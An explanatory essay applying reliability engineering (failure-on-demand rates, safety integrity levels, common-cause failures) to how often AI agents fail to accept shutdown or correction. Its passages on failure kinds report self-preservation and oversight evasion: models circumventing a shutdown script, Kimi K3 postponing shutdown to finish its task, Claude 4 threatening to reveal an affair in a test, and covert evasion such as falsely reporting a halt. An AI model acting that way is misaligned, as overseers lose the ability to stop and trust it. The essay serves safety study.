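# How reliably must AI systems accept correction? Failure rates across many copies and rare critical moments

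## What counts as a failure to accept correction

Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept correction from the people responsible for it and not to work against it. A correction is any instruction or action by which those people stop, pause, roll back, retrain or replace the system. Researchers first studied corrigibility as a theoretical problem about agents far more capable than any that existed. It is now a practical problem, because companies run very many copies of language models at once as agents that write code, browse the web and send email with little supervision, and people must be able to stop them. No machine obeys such orders every time, so the useful question is how often it fails. Engineers have asked this about emergency equipment for decades.

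The reasons for a correction are mostly mundane. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) lists three. The developers may have specified the wrong goal, as when they build a chatbot to win users' approval and it flatters them. The goal may be right, but the system may generalise it badly to unfamiliar situations. The developers may also change their minds after release.

### The original definition

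The technical sense of the word comes from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*. Three of the four worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. They required at least four things of a corrigible system:

1. It tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to change it or switch it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
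3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least reports the breakage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds other systems, so anything it builds must be corrigible too.

Soares and colleagues considered an agent that maximises a score and has a shutdown button, and proved that a badly chosen score for shutting down gives the agent a reason to tamper. Suppose finishing the task is worth 10 points to the agent, a shutdown is worth 0, and there is an even chance that somebody presses the button. The agent can use a trick that lowers the task's value by 1 point but cuts the chance of a press to one in ten. It expects 0.5 × 10 = 5 points without the trick and 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 with it, so it uses the trick. Making shutdown more attractive can create the opposite problem. If a shutdown is worth 20, the agent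 expects 15 points by leaving the button alone and 18.9 by giving up 1 point of task value to make a press 90% likely, so it has a reason to frighten its programmers into pressing the button.

How far this applies to real systems is open to dispute. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent may have many goals, including respect for human preferences, and that staying switched on can serve one of them without serving the goals as a whole. The objection seems right, but it concerns how often systems will resist, not what counts as resistance.

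Counting failures requires narrower definitions than the four conditions. An episode is one complete run of one copy of a model on one task. A correction demand occurs when somebody issues a correction that the system ought to accept, and a correction failure is a demand that the system does not meet. Whether the system ought to accept a correction depends on who issues it and in what circumstances. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) defines corrigibility as acceptance of correction, modification or shutdown by *authorised* operators, and Thorstad ties the required behaviour to particular circumstances because the desirable shutdown behaviour may differ between them. If a stranger hides the words "terminate immediately" in a web page, no correction demand has occurred, and a system that obeys has made a false stop. A false stop is the acceptance of a halt or change that was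 mistaken or that came from someone with no right to order it.

Counting failures by demands mostly captures violations of the first of the four conditions. A system could violate the third condition by neglecting a broken shutdown button for months, and nobody would record a failure until somebody pressed the button.

### Four kinds of correction failure

In the mildest kind of failure, a command gets lost or the system misreads it. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted a shutdown request partway through recorded work sessions of AI agents and asked models to continue from there. A model could stop, postpone, refuse, or check the request's digital signature. One request told the agent that it had used 95% of its token budget (its allowance of text) and must terminate at once. Kimi K3 mistook this order for a deadline and answered, "I need to quickly apply the fix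 before running out of budget." In other responses, models treated genuine requests as suspicious, often without running the signature check that would have verified them.

A model that misreads an instruction can appear to be defying it. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which models working through maths problems learned that their next request for a problem would trigger a shutdown script. Several leading models got around the script and kept answering. When a Google DeepMind team specified that the models should shut themselves down by continuing to request problems, the apparent resistance disappeared in all three models it tested.

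In the second kind, the system interprets the command correctly but puts its task first. Kimi K3 again did this when it confirmed that a scheduled shutdown order was real, then asked to postpone the shutdown because its fix was finished but not yet submitted. A system can fail in this way without any wish to survive.

A system knowingly resists when it recognises a genuine correction and acts to defeat it. It might refuse outright, disable the script that would stop it, or pressure the people who gave the order. In a test that Thorstad recounts, Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Such a system targets the correction itself, unlike one that puts its task first and treats the correction as an interruption to get past.

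Covert evasion is resistance that the system conceals. The system might report that it has stopped while a process keeps running, or behave as its developers wish only while they can still change it. Soares and colleagues described the extreme case in 2015, in which an agent pursues the goal its programmers intended until it is powerful enough to avoid correction, then goes back to its own goal.

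These are four causes, and one observation may fit several of them. When Biyani and colleagues gave models no way to verify a request, about three quarters of the failures were silent, meaning the agent kept working without postponing or openly refusing. That could be a lost command, a preference for the task or a quiet refusal. Where a model did give a reason, a second model sorted the explanations into categories, but Biyani and colleagues do not treat these as proof of motive. Reliability engineers distinguish the failure mode, which is how a failure shows itself, from the failure cause (Lundteigen 2026, *Reliability and Safety Analysis*, a university course text). Typical modes are that a function does not happen at all, as when a model ignores a stop order; that it happens too early or too late, as when a model postpones stopping; or that it happens when nobody needs it, as in a false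 stop.

The cause of a failure matters because different causes need different fixes. Clearer commands help when a model misreads an instruction, but not when it covertly evades one. Developers also can't solve the problem simply by training a model to halt at the slightest hint. Biyani and colleagues also planted fake stop orders in data files, which the models had no way to verify, and found that the models most obedient to genuine requests were the easiest to stop with fake ones.

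### A fuel valve, and how to count its failures

A refinery furnace has an emergency valve on its fuel pipe. The valve is nearly always open, but it must close if the furnace malfunctions. Each such malfunction is a demand, and closing is the valve's safety function.

Failure has to be defined, even for a device as simple as a valve. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Failures and Failure Classification* gives the example of a shutdown valve that must close within 15 seconds. A valve that takes longer has failed, even if it eventually closes. An AI agent needs a similar limit on what it may do after being told to stop. The instruction might allow it to finish the current line of code, or to undo a half-completed database change. Without a stated limit, two observers could count the same behaviour differently.

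The basic measure is the probability of failure on demand, written *q* here: the share of demands on which the function fails. Brown (2000), in *Determination of Safety Requirements for Safety-Related Protection and Control Systems*, gives the relation that makes it useful:

frequency of accidents with the valve = *q* × frequency of accidents without it

If the furnace would cause a fire once in ten years without a valve, a valve with *q* = 0.01 reduces that to once in a thousand years on average. People often express *q* in "nines". A *q* of 0.01 means 99% success, or two nines, and 0.001 means 99.9%, or three.

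Some safety functions work so often that failures per demand stop being the natural unit. A controller that holds a temperature below a limit all day faces something close to one endless demand, and engineers count its dangerous failures per hour instead. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, puts the dividing line at one demand a year. It sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), with a separate scale on each side of the line. Lundteigen reproduces the ranges:

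| Level | Low demand (at most one a year): probability of failure on demand | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour | Success on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.000001 to 0.00001 | more than 90% (one nine) |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 | more than 99% (two nines) |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 | more than 99.9% (three nines) |
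| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 0.000000001 to 0.00000001 | more than 99.99% (four nines) |

The last column restates the low-demand column. Lundteigen and Rausand give the same ranges in *Concepts and Requirements*. They describe SIL 2 as fewer than one failure in 100 demands for a function that seldom acts, or fewer than one failure in 100 years for one that acts often or all the time.

The choice of unit makes a large difference for AI. If a model runs a million episodes a day and its operators issue a correction in one of every thousand, it faces 1,000 demands a day. With *q* = 0.001, it fails one of them daily, or about 0.04 an hour. That falls within SIL 2 when measured per demand but misses even SIL 1 by a factor of about 4,000 when measured per hour. The hourly comparison is a little too harsh, since that scale counts only dangerous failures and most ignored stop orders would waste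 a few minutes of someone's time. It therefore helps to count critical demands separately, meaning those where a failure could cause severe or irreversible harm. They may be rare enough to belong in the low-demand column even if routine corrections to the same model belong in the other.

*q* also covers only one step in correcting a model, because someone must first notice that a correction is needed and issue it. Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), treats a person who has to act as part of the safety system, and typically assumes that the person fails one time in ten when called on to act. Making the model perfectly corrigible would not reduce this human failure rate.

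### Why the faults stay hidden

MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a December 2025 essay by a former ExxonMobil reliability engineer, applies another engineering distinction to AI, between evident and hidden failures. An evident failure, such as a flat tyre on a moving car, shows up in normal operation. A hidden failure is a fault in something people rarely use, such as a flat spare, and goes unnoticed until they need it. The refinery valve can fail in this hidden way, because it can be stuck open for months while the furnace runs normally. If the furnace then malfunctions, the valve does not close, and what would have been an expensive shutdown becomes a deadly fire.

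For a valve, engineers can calculate what the hiding costs. Let dangerous faults arise at a constant rate λ per hour, and let technicians test the valve every τ hours and repair whatever they find. Just after a test the chance of a hidden fault is zero. It then climbs almost in a straight line to about λτ just before the next test, so the average over the interval is half of that:

*q* ≈ λτ / 2

Lundteigen uses a rate of three faults per million hours for a valve tested yearly (every 8,760 hours). That gives *q* ≈ 0.013, in the SIL 1 range. Testing the same valve monthly lowers *q* to about 0.0011, in the SIL 2 range, because people find its faults sooner.

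This works only if the test finds the fault, and tests often miss some faults. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* gives several reasons. Fully testing some components, such as the powder canisters that suppress explosions, would destroy them. Other tests would expose workers to hazardous pressure or toxic material, and some components cannot be tested in the usual way while the plant is running.

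Acceptance of correction resembles a standby function. Most episodes finish without anyone trying to stop the agent, and these episodes look the same whether or not the agent would have obeyed. A million successful episodes in a day therefore provide very little evidence about *q*. Routine interruptions test the function only partially. Biyani and colleagues found that a model that follows shutdown requests in one setting may not do so in another. The demands that matter most are also the hardest to stage, because it would be dangerous to create a real emergency just to test the agent's response.

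The MIRI essay raises a worry that doesn't apply to refineries. Developers can build tests that tempt a model to misbehave, and a failure in such a test is at least evident. If they then train the model to pass those tests, it may behave better, or it may get better at concealing misbehavior, which would turn an evident failure into a hidden one.

### Random and systematic failures

IEC 61508 also divides failures by origin. A random hardware failure comes from physical degradation, such as corrosion or fatigue, and happens at an unpredictable time. A systematic failure comes from an existing fault and recurs whenever the right conditions arise, until somebody changes the design or the procedure. Lundteigen gives the example of a smoke detector installed in the wrong place, where the device works perfectly but will never detect smoke.

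Correction failures in AI models are nearly all systematic in this sense. A model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, do not wear out. If a model misreads budget warnings as deadlines, every copy has that fault from the start, and fixing it means changing the model or the software around it. It can still make sense to give such failures a probability. Lundteigen and Rausand point out that a failure can count as random when its triggering condition occurs at random. Language models add further randomness because they usually sample their words, so the same command may succeed on one run and fail on the next.

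*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) sets out how *q* arises without any wear. List the possible demands *x*, let *P*(*x*) be how often each one occurs in use, and let *O*(*x*) be 1 if the system fails dangerously on that demand and 0 if it does not. Then

*q* = Σ *P*(*x*) × *O*(*x*)

where the sum runs over all demands. Time does not appear in the formula. What does appear is the mix of demands, so the same model can have a low *q* at a company that issues clear, signed stop commands and a high one at a company that types hints into a chat window. A developer who quotes a single failure rate for a model is quoting it for some particular mix.

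The safety integrity level (SIL) table is more useful as a scale for failure rates than as a way to certify AI systems. Engineers qualify conventional software for a level largely by following rigorous development methods, since software has no physical wear to measure. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that these methods do not carry over well to machine learning, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn. Careful engineering of the training process therefore does not establish that the trained model will stop when told to.

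Unlike a valve, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently because of it, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A model that covertly evades correction could also choose to fail when failure would do the most damage.

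## How small failure rates add up over many copies and long tasks

A model that fails to accept correction once in every 10,000 attempts would look flawless to anyone who tried to stop it a few hundred times. Whether that failure rate is low enough depends largely on how many times people need to correct the model.

### The chance of at least one failure

Suppose a model faces *n* correction demands and fails each with probability *q*. Suppose also that the failures are independent, meaning that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely. The model accepts any single correction with probability 1 − *q*, so it accepts all of them with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Therefore

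P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

When *q* is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − *q* is very close to −*q*, which gives a simpler version:

P(at least one failure) ≈ 1 − e^(−*nq*)

The product *nq* is the expected number of failures. When it is far below 1, the chance of any failure is roughly *nq*, so doubling the number of demands doubles the risk. At *nq* = 1 the chance is 63%, and at *nq* = 5 it is above 99%. The forum post *AI demands unprecedented reliability* says, "If your technique mostly works, it will surely fail." That is true when *nq* is well above 1, but an imperfect technique with a low enough *q* can keep *nq* small even for a very large *n*.

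The model from the previous section receives 1,000 correction demands a day, or 365,000 a year. If *q* is 1 in 10,000, the operators should expect about 36 failures a year, or one every ten days. The chance of a year with no failures is e^(−36.5), about one in seven quadrillion.

The same formula gives the *q* needed to meet a target. To keep the yearly chance of any failure at 1%, set 1 − e^(−365,000*q*) equal to 0.01 and solve:

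*q* = −ln(0.99) / 365,000 ≈ 0.0000000275

That is 2.75 failures per 100 million demands, about 1/360 of the lowest failure rate in the range for SIL 4, the most demanding safety level in IEC 61508.

| Failure rate per demand | Expected failures a year | Chance of any failure in a day | Chance of any failure in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 365 | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 36.5 | 9.5% | nearly 100% |
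| 1 in 100,000 | 3.65 | 1% | 97% |
| 1 in a million | 0.365 | 0.1% | 31% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.0365 | 0.01% | 3.6% |
| 2.75 in 100 million | 0.01 | 0.003% | 1% |

Real demands differ in difficulty. If demand number *i* has its own failure probability *qᵢ*, the model accepts all of them with probability (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂)…(1 − *qₙ*), and

P(at least one failure) = 1 − ∏(1 − *qᵢ*) ≈ 1 − e^(−Σ*qᵢ*)

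When failure rates differ between demands, the expected number of failures is the sum Σ*qᵢ* instead of *nq*, so a small group of difficult demands can produce most of the failures. Suppose that 99% of the yearly demands are clear stop commands with a failure rate of one in a million, and that the other 1% are ambiguous and fail one time in 100. The clear commands would then cause about 0.4 expected failures a year and the ambiguous ones would cause 36.5, so making the clear commands perfectly reliable would barely change the total.

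Copies of one model share their weights, so their failures are unlikely to be fully independent. The expected number of failures is still Σ*qᵢ*, because expectations add up whether or not events are related, and the chance of at least one failure still can't exceed that sum. But the timing can change, and the year's 36 failures might all come on one afternoon. Interactions between agents can also change the individual probabilities. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) showed that agents that are corrigible individually can become incorrigible as a group.

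### Why demands are the right count

The expected number of failures is *q* times the number of episodes that contain a correction the model could refuse. In the running example, only 1 episode in 1,000 does. Companies usually report usage as total queries or episodes, and multiplying *q* by that total would give 36,500 failures a year, a thousand times too many.

The opposite mistake is to include episodes in which no one corrects the model, which makes the developer look better. Dividing 36 failures by all 365 million episodes gives a failure rate of about one in 10 million, which looks like 99.99999% reliability, but the model still ignores one correction in 10,000.

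Operators could halve the number of recorded failures to accept correction by issuing half as many corrections, but the mistakes they left uncorrected would go ahead. A falling failure count is a good sign only if people still stop the system when they should.

One decision can also create many demands at once. If the million daily episodes each last an hour and start evenly through the day, about 42,000 copies are running at any moment. An order to halt all of them creates 42,000 demands. With *q* at 1 in 10,000 and independent failures, about four copies would keep running, and the chance that every copy stops is only 1.6%. Those four might be harmless if they are summarising documents, but a company that halts every copy probably has a serious reason.

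### Long tasks

The same multiplication applies within a single long task. If a task has *s* steps, each step fails with probability *p*, and any failure ruins the task, the agent succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)ˢ. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 steps, it completes a 100-step task 90% of the time and a 1,000-step task only 37% of the time.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied a continuous version of this model to data from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. METR had run agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, and measured each task's length by how long a human took to do it. Ord suggested that an agent has a roughly constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, given that it has not failed already. With a hazard rate *λ*, its chance of completing a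 task of length *t* is

S(*t*) = e^(−*λt*)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, so each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Under this model, an agent should succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, 99% on tasks about 1/70 as long, and 99.9% on tasks about 1/700 as long, so reducing a small failure rate by a factor of ten requires tasks about a tenth as long.

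A constant hazard fit the data decently but not exactly. It implies that the task length for 80% success is 3.1 times shorter than the length for 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR study that Ord used, found it to be four to six times shorter. The study had too few tasks to measure success rates such as 95% with confidence, and corrections would need to succeed far more than 95% of the time.

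Ord abandoned the constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026). Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve to the METR data, the Weibull distribution:

S(*t*) = e^(−(*t*/*b*)ᵏ)

Here *b* sets the time scale, and *k* determines whether the hazard stays constant (*k* = 1), falls (*k* < 1) or rises (*k* > 1) as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated *k* at around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. The value of *k* matters most at high reliability. For an agent with a ten-hour half-life, the constant-hazard model predicts 99% success on tasks of about nine minutes. With *k* = 0.6, the figure is about 31 seconds. METR's own curve, the log-logistic, fits slightly better than the Weibull and predicts a length 20 times greater, so Ord calls the 99% figures "deeply uncertain".

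The hazard can appear to fall across a set of tasks even when it is constant within each one. Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes and the other half 100 minutes, each with a constant hazard. Average success is 72% on 10-minute tasks and 25% on 100-minute tasks. Extrapolating from the 72% with a single constant hazard would predict only 3.6% success on 100-minute tasks. The hazard appears to fall only because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier kind.

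In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proved that this ambiguity affects the METR curves in general and proposed resolving it by running the same task more than once. If the hazard is constant, an agent is exactly as likely to succeed on both of two runs of a task of length *t* as on one run of a task of length 2*t*. If the hazard falls as the agent works, the agent is less likely to fail in the second half of the long task than in the first, so it should succeed on the long run more often than on both short ones.

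In METR's data, Zhao found no evidence that the hazard falls. In the older of two data releases, the comparison suggested that it rises for five leading models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. Results from the newer release depended on how METR obtained the human times. The method assumes that repeated runs are independent and that the mix of difficulty does not change with task length. The data can't confirm either assumption. An apparent rise could also mean that tasks get harder for AI faster than they get longer for humans. So Hamilton's curve may describe METR's collection of tasks well, but it doesn't show that an agent becomes safer the longer it runs.

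These findings concern success at tasks, and METR did not test whether agents would stop when told to. An agent may fail to fix a bug but halt when told to, or work competently for ten hours and then ignore a stop order so it can submit the result. Longer tasks still matter for correction in at least two ways. They leave more time for a correction to become necessary, which increases *n*. Some corrections must also hold for a long time. If an operator tells an agent to leave a database alone for its next 1,000 steps, and the agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of violating the order at each step, the chance of at least one violation is about 1%.

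### Nayebi's mathematical guarantee

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) takes a different approach. It designs an agent for which accepting correction is provably the best option, then bounds how far a real agent can fall short of that design. It uses the off-switch game, a simplified model in which an assistant is considering an action. The assistant can act without approval, wait for a human to approve the action or switch the assistant off, or switch itself off. The assistant and the human may each see only part of the situation.

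Nayebi first proved that an agent maximising a single ordinary reward can't satisfy all of Soares and colleagues' conditions in every environment, in particular where it can rewrite its own reward. The proposed agent instead has five utilities (scores for how good an outcome is), in order of priority:

1. Deference, which is +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.
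2. Switch access, a penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness, which is +1 if everything the assistant tells the human is true and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact, a penalty of up to 1 for changing how achievable various other goals are.
5. Task reward, which must lie between −*B* and *B* for some fixed *B*.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of these, with weights α₁ > α₂ > α₃ > α₄ > α₅. The gaps between the weights must be large enough that no gain on lower-weighted terms can offset a loss on a higher-weighted one. In the simplest case, the impact penalty is either 0 or 1. With *B* = 1 and weights of 8, 5, 4, 3 and 1, an assistant that waits scores at least 8 − 4 − 3 − 1 = 0, even if everything else goes badly. One that acts without approval scores at most −8 + 4 + 1 = −3. Waiting scores at least 3 points more, which is the safety margin for deference. The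 same calculation gives a margin of 3 for honesty and 1 for low impact.

A trained agent would only approximate this design. Let ε be its planning error (how far its behaviour falls short of the best possible score) plus four times the largest error in its learned utilities. If the agent acts without approval with probability P, it loses at least 3P points compared with waiting. An agent whose shortfall is at most ε therefore can't do this with probability above ε/3. Adding the corresponding limits for lying and for high-impact behaviour gives Nayebi's single-step bound:

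P(failure) ≤ ε × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)

where the Δs are the three margins. With the example weights the bound is 5ε/3. It is linear, so halving the errors halves the bound.

The result is useful because it connects a failure rate to quantities that developers could try to reduce, but it requires extreme accuracy. If each correction in the running example were a separate single-step game, guaranteeing at most 2.75 failures per 100 million would require ε below about 1.7 hundred-millionths of a point, where the best possible total score is 13 points. The abstract describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, which is an average, but the theorem requires a limit on the error in every situation. A model with a very low average error could still be badly wrong in a rare emergency when somebody needs to stop it.

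Nayebi's Theorem 3 extends the bound to *T* successive steps. The agent now discounts the future, so that a reward one step later counts γ times as much as a reward now, with γ between 0 and 1. The theorem has the form

P(any failure in *T* steps) ≤ error × margin factor × (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(*T*−1))

It also has a condition. Behaving well now might cost the agent rewards later, so each margin must exceed an upper limit on that later loss,

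*D* = 2*B*max γ / (1 − γ)

where *B*max = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + *B*α₅ is a limit on the size of any one step's score, whether positive or negative. Nayebi kept this condition in the version published in February 2026.

The condition turns out to be very restrictive. The example weights have *B*max = 21 and a smallest margin of 1, so γ would have to be below 1/43. Better weights help only a little, as a short derivation shows:

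- The low-impact margin is smaller than α₄, so α₄ must exceed *D*.
- α₂ and α₃ are larger than α₄, so they exceed *D* too.
- The deference margin is 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2*B*α₅. For this to exceed *D*, α₁ must exceed 2*D*.
- *B*max is therefore more than 2*D* + *D* + *D* + *D* = 5*D*. Substituting the definition of *D* gives 1 − γ > 10γ, or γ < 1/11.

The low-impact margin and the ordering of the weights together require γ to be below 1/9, and the deference margin lowers this bound to 1/11. An agent with γ this low gives the next step less than a tenth of the weight of the present one, and the step after that less than a hundredth.

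The last factor in the bound grows as γ gets smaller, and for ten steps it is about 2.6 billion at γ = 1/11. At that value, the theorem can't rule out even certain failure over ten steps unless the rest of the bound is below about four ten-billionths. By comparison, if each step failed with probability at most *p*, adding the probabilities would bound the ten-step risk at 10*p*.

Nayebi's 2025 proof gives a looser limit, γ up to 1/3 in the best case, because it raises one weight at a time. But the weights have to stay in order, so raising α₄ far enough also raises those above it, and *B*max with them. For higher values of γ, Nayebi suggests clipping rewards (capping their size), but this can't extend the argument past γ = 1/2, because a cap on every step's reward also caps the margins. Even at 1/2, the factor would be 1,023 for ten steps and about 10³⁰ for 100.

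The factor grows so quickly because the theorem measures the agent's planning error from the start of the task. With heavy discounting, misbehaviour at step ten barely reduces the value calculated at step one, so an agent can be nearly optimal overall and still behave badly late in the task. Assuming that the agent plans nearly optimally from every step onward should make the bound grow in proportion to *T*, although the limit on γ would remain. As it stands, Theorem 3 offers no practical assurance about long tasks, but a weak upper bound is not evidence that Nayebi's agent would often resist correction.

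Nayebi also proved that no algorithm can determine, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof constructs an agent that runs an arbitrary program and misbehaves if and only if the program finishes. An algorithm that could always determine whether such an agent is safe could also determine whether any program finishes, which Alan Turing showed is impossible. The result covers all possible agents over unlimited time, so it doesn't rule out proving a particular agent safe or estimating its failure rate.

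Nayebi argued that checking is feasible for a limited number of steps, and recommended repeated audits in a January 2026 talk. The test in the 2025 proof runs the agent many times, scores each run 1 for a violation and 0 for none, slightly randomises the results, and declares the agent safe if their average is below a quarter. This distinguishes an agent that always fails from one that never does, but an agent that fails once in 10,000 runs would pass easily.

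### Failures that people catch and reverse

The compounding formulas treat every failure as final, which is often too pessimistic. If an agent ignores a stop order and an engineer kills the process ten seconds later, the failure may have no lasting effect. Let *r* be the chance that somebody notices a failure and reverses it before it does lasting harm. The rate of unrecovered failures is then *q*(1 − *r*), and

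P(at least one unrecovered failure) ≈ 1 − e^(−*nq*(1 − *r*))

In the running example, with *q* at 1 in 10,000, recovering 90% of failures cuts the expected number of unrecovered failures from about 36 a year to 3.65. Recovering 99% cuts it to 0.365, which leaves a 31% chance of at least one in a year. Reducing that chance to 1% would require recovering about 99.97% of failures.

This is a strong objection to treating every ignored command as a disaster, and it gives developers a second way to reduce risk. Improving *r* from 90% to 99% helps as much as making the model ten times more reliable. But a high *r* is hard to achieve. If one person has to notice and respond, *r* would be about 90% under HSE's usual assumption that people fail one time in ten. In Biyani and colleagues' tests without verification, about three quarters of the failures were silent, so no refusal would have alerted operators.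 Repeating the command may not help much either, because a model that misreads a certain kind of stop order will probably misread it again. Cutting off the model's computing power or network access does not depend on its cooperation.

The value of *r* also varies between failures, so the correct total is Σ*qᵢ*(1 − *rᵢ*). Monitoring cannot raise *rᵢ* for an action that nobody can undo. If 5% of the 36 failures involve an irreversible action, such as deleting the only copy of a database, the operators should expect nearly two unrecovered failures a year, even if they catch and reverse all the others.

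A commenter on *AI demands unprecedented reliability* recommends assuming that AI containment will sometimes fail and having a fallback simple enough to work when it does. The commenter's example is the core catcher in some nuclear reactors, a specially shaped floor that spreads out molten fuel after every cooling system has failed. It works without pumps or an operator.

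## When copies and safeguards fail together

Copies of one model share all their weights, so whatever makes one copy ignore a stop order may do the same to the rest. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several components fail together for the same reason. For AI agents, the reason could be a single input, such as an email that reaches every agent in a company or a web page that thousands of them read. It could also be an update, because a developer who retrains a model or edits its standing instructions changes every copy at once. Agents also message each other, so if one copy wrongly concludes that a stop order is fake, the mistake could spread to others.

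### One failure a day, or a million at once

Suppose a million copies of a model each receive one stop order a day. In the first case, each copy has a 1 in a million chance of ignoring its order, independently of the others, so about one copy fails per day. In the second case, every copy obeys unless a shared trigger occurs, which makes them all fail. The trigger has a 1 in a million chance of occurring on any given day. The average is still one failure a day, but all million copies fail together, about once in 2,700 years.

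In the first case, a developer who issued three million test orders would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. In the second case, three million orders issued on an ordinary day would produce no failures, and the copies would have a 96% chance of getting through a century without one. Testing more copies wouldn't help, because they would all respond alike. The developer would have to vary the conditions until a test included the trigger, and then a single copy would be enough to expose the fault.

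Which case is worse depends on how much harm one failure can do. If a single ignored order could cause a catastrophe, the first case is far worse, because it produces a failure on most days and the second will probably go centuries without one. But if an engineer can kill one stray process in ten seconds and nobody can kill a million, the second case is worse, because people would reverse nearly all the failures in the first case and very few in the second.

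Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes. Let ρ be the correlation between the failures of any two copies, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the copies always fail together. For *N* copies that each fail with probability *p*, the variance of the number of failures (a measure of how widely it swings around its average) is

Var(failures) = *Np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]

With a million copies and *p* at 1 in a million, the variance in the number of failures is about 1 when ρ = 0 and about a million when ρ = 1. A correlation of only 0.001, which would be very hard to detect by watching two copies, raises the variance to about 1,000.

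### Why some inputs defeat everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out how much failures overlap when some inputs are harder than others. They were studying N-version programming, in which several programmers independently write a program to the same specification and the system uses the majority's answer. Let θ(*x*) be the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on input *x*. The average of θ over all inputs is *p*, the failure rate of a typical program. Two independently written programs both fail on input *x* with probability θ(*x*)², and averaging this over all inputs gives

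P(both fail) = E[θ²] = *p*² + Var(θ)

If the two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail would be *p*². The extra term, the variance of θ, is zero only if every input is equally hard. Programmers working independently can therefore write programs that tend to fail on the same inputs. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%.

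The gap can be much bigger. Suppose one input in 1,000 has θ = 0.1 and all the others have θ = 0. Then *p* is 1 in 10,000, and if failures were independent, a joint failure would occur once in 100 million inputs. The true rate is 0.001 × 0.1², or once in 100,000 inputs, which is 1,000 times as high. A low average failure rate therefore doesn't show that failures are independent.

The formula also applies to copies of a model, if θ(*x*) is the chance that one run of the model fails on demand *x*. A model that always gave the same response to the same demand would have θ equal to 0 or 1 for every demand. Then θ² = θ, so the chance that both copies fail is *p*, and the second copy adds no protection. Because language models sample their words at random, θ can lie between 0 and 1.

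Copies that work on unrelated tasks and receive different commands may still fail almost independently, but an order to halt everything gives them all the same command. In the earlier example, such an order reached about 42,000 running copies, and with *q* at 1 in 10,000, about four of them would keep going. If copies instead fail only on a rare kind of halt order, which makes up 1 in 1,000 of all halt orders, and each copy has a 10% chance of failing on it, *q* is still 1 in 10,000. Then 999 out of 1,000 halt orders would stop every copy, and the other would leave about 4,200 running, so the average would still be about four. In practice, each copy would be at a different point in a different task, which would weaken the link between their failures but probably not remove it.

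If a test report gives only an average failure rate, readers can't tell which of these situations applies. Developers could find out by issuing each test command several times, because the share of pairs of runs in which both fail is an estimate of E[θ²].

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine each write a program from the same specification without discussing it. The programs had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested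 reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and all but four were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two tests eight programs failed.

In a preliminary analysis, Knight and Leveson found that all the common faults involved programs from both universities, so the students hadn't simply picked up bad habits from classmates. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact mathematics but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not just when it is zero. About half of all faults involved two or more programs. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer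 in the group shared several faults with others.

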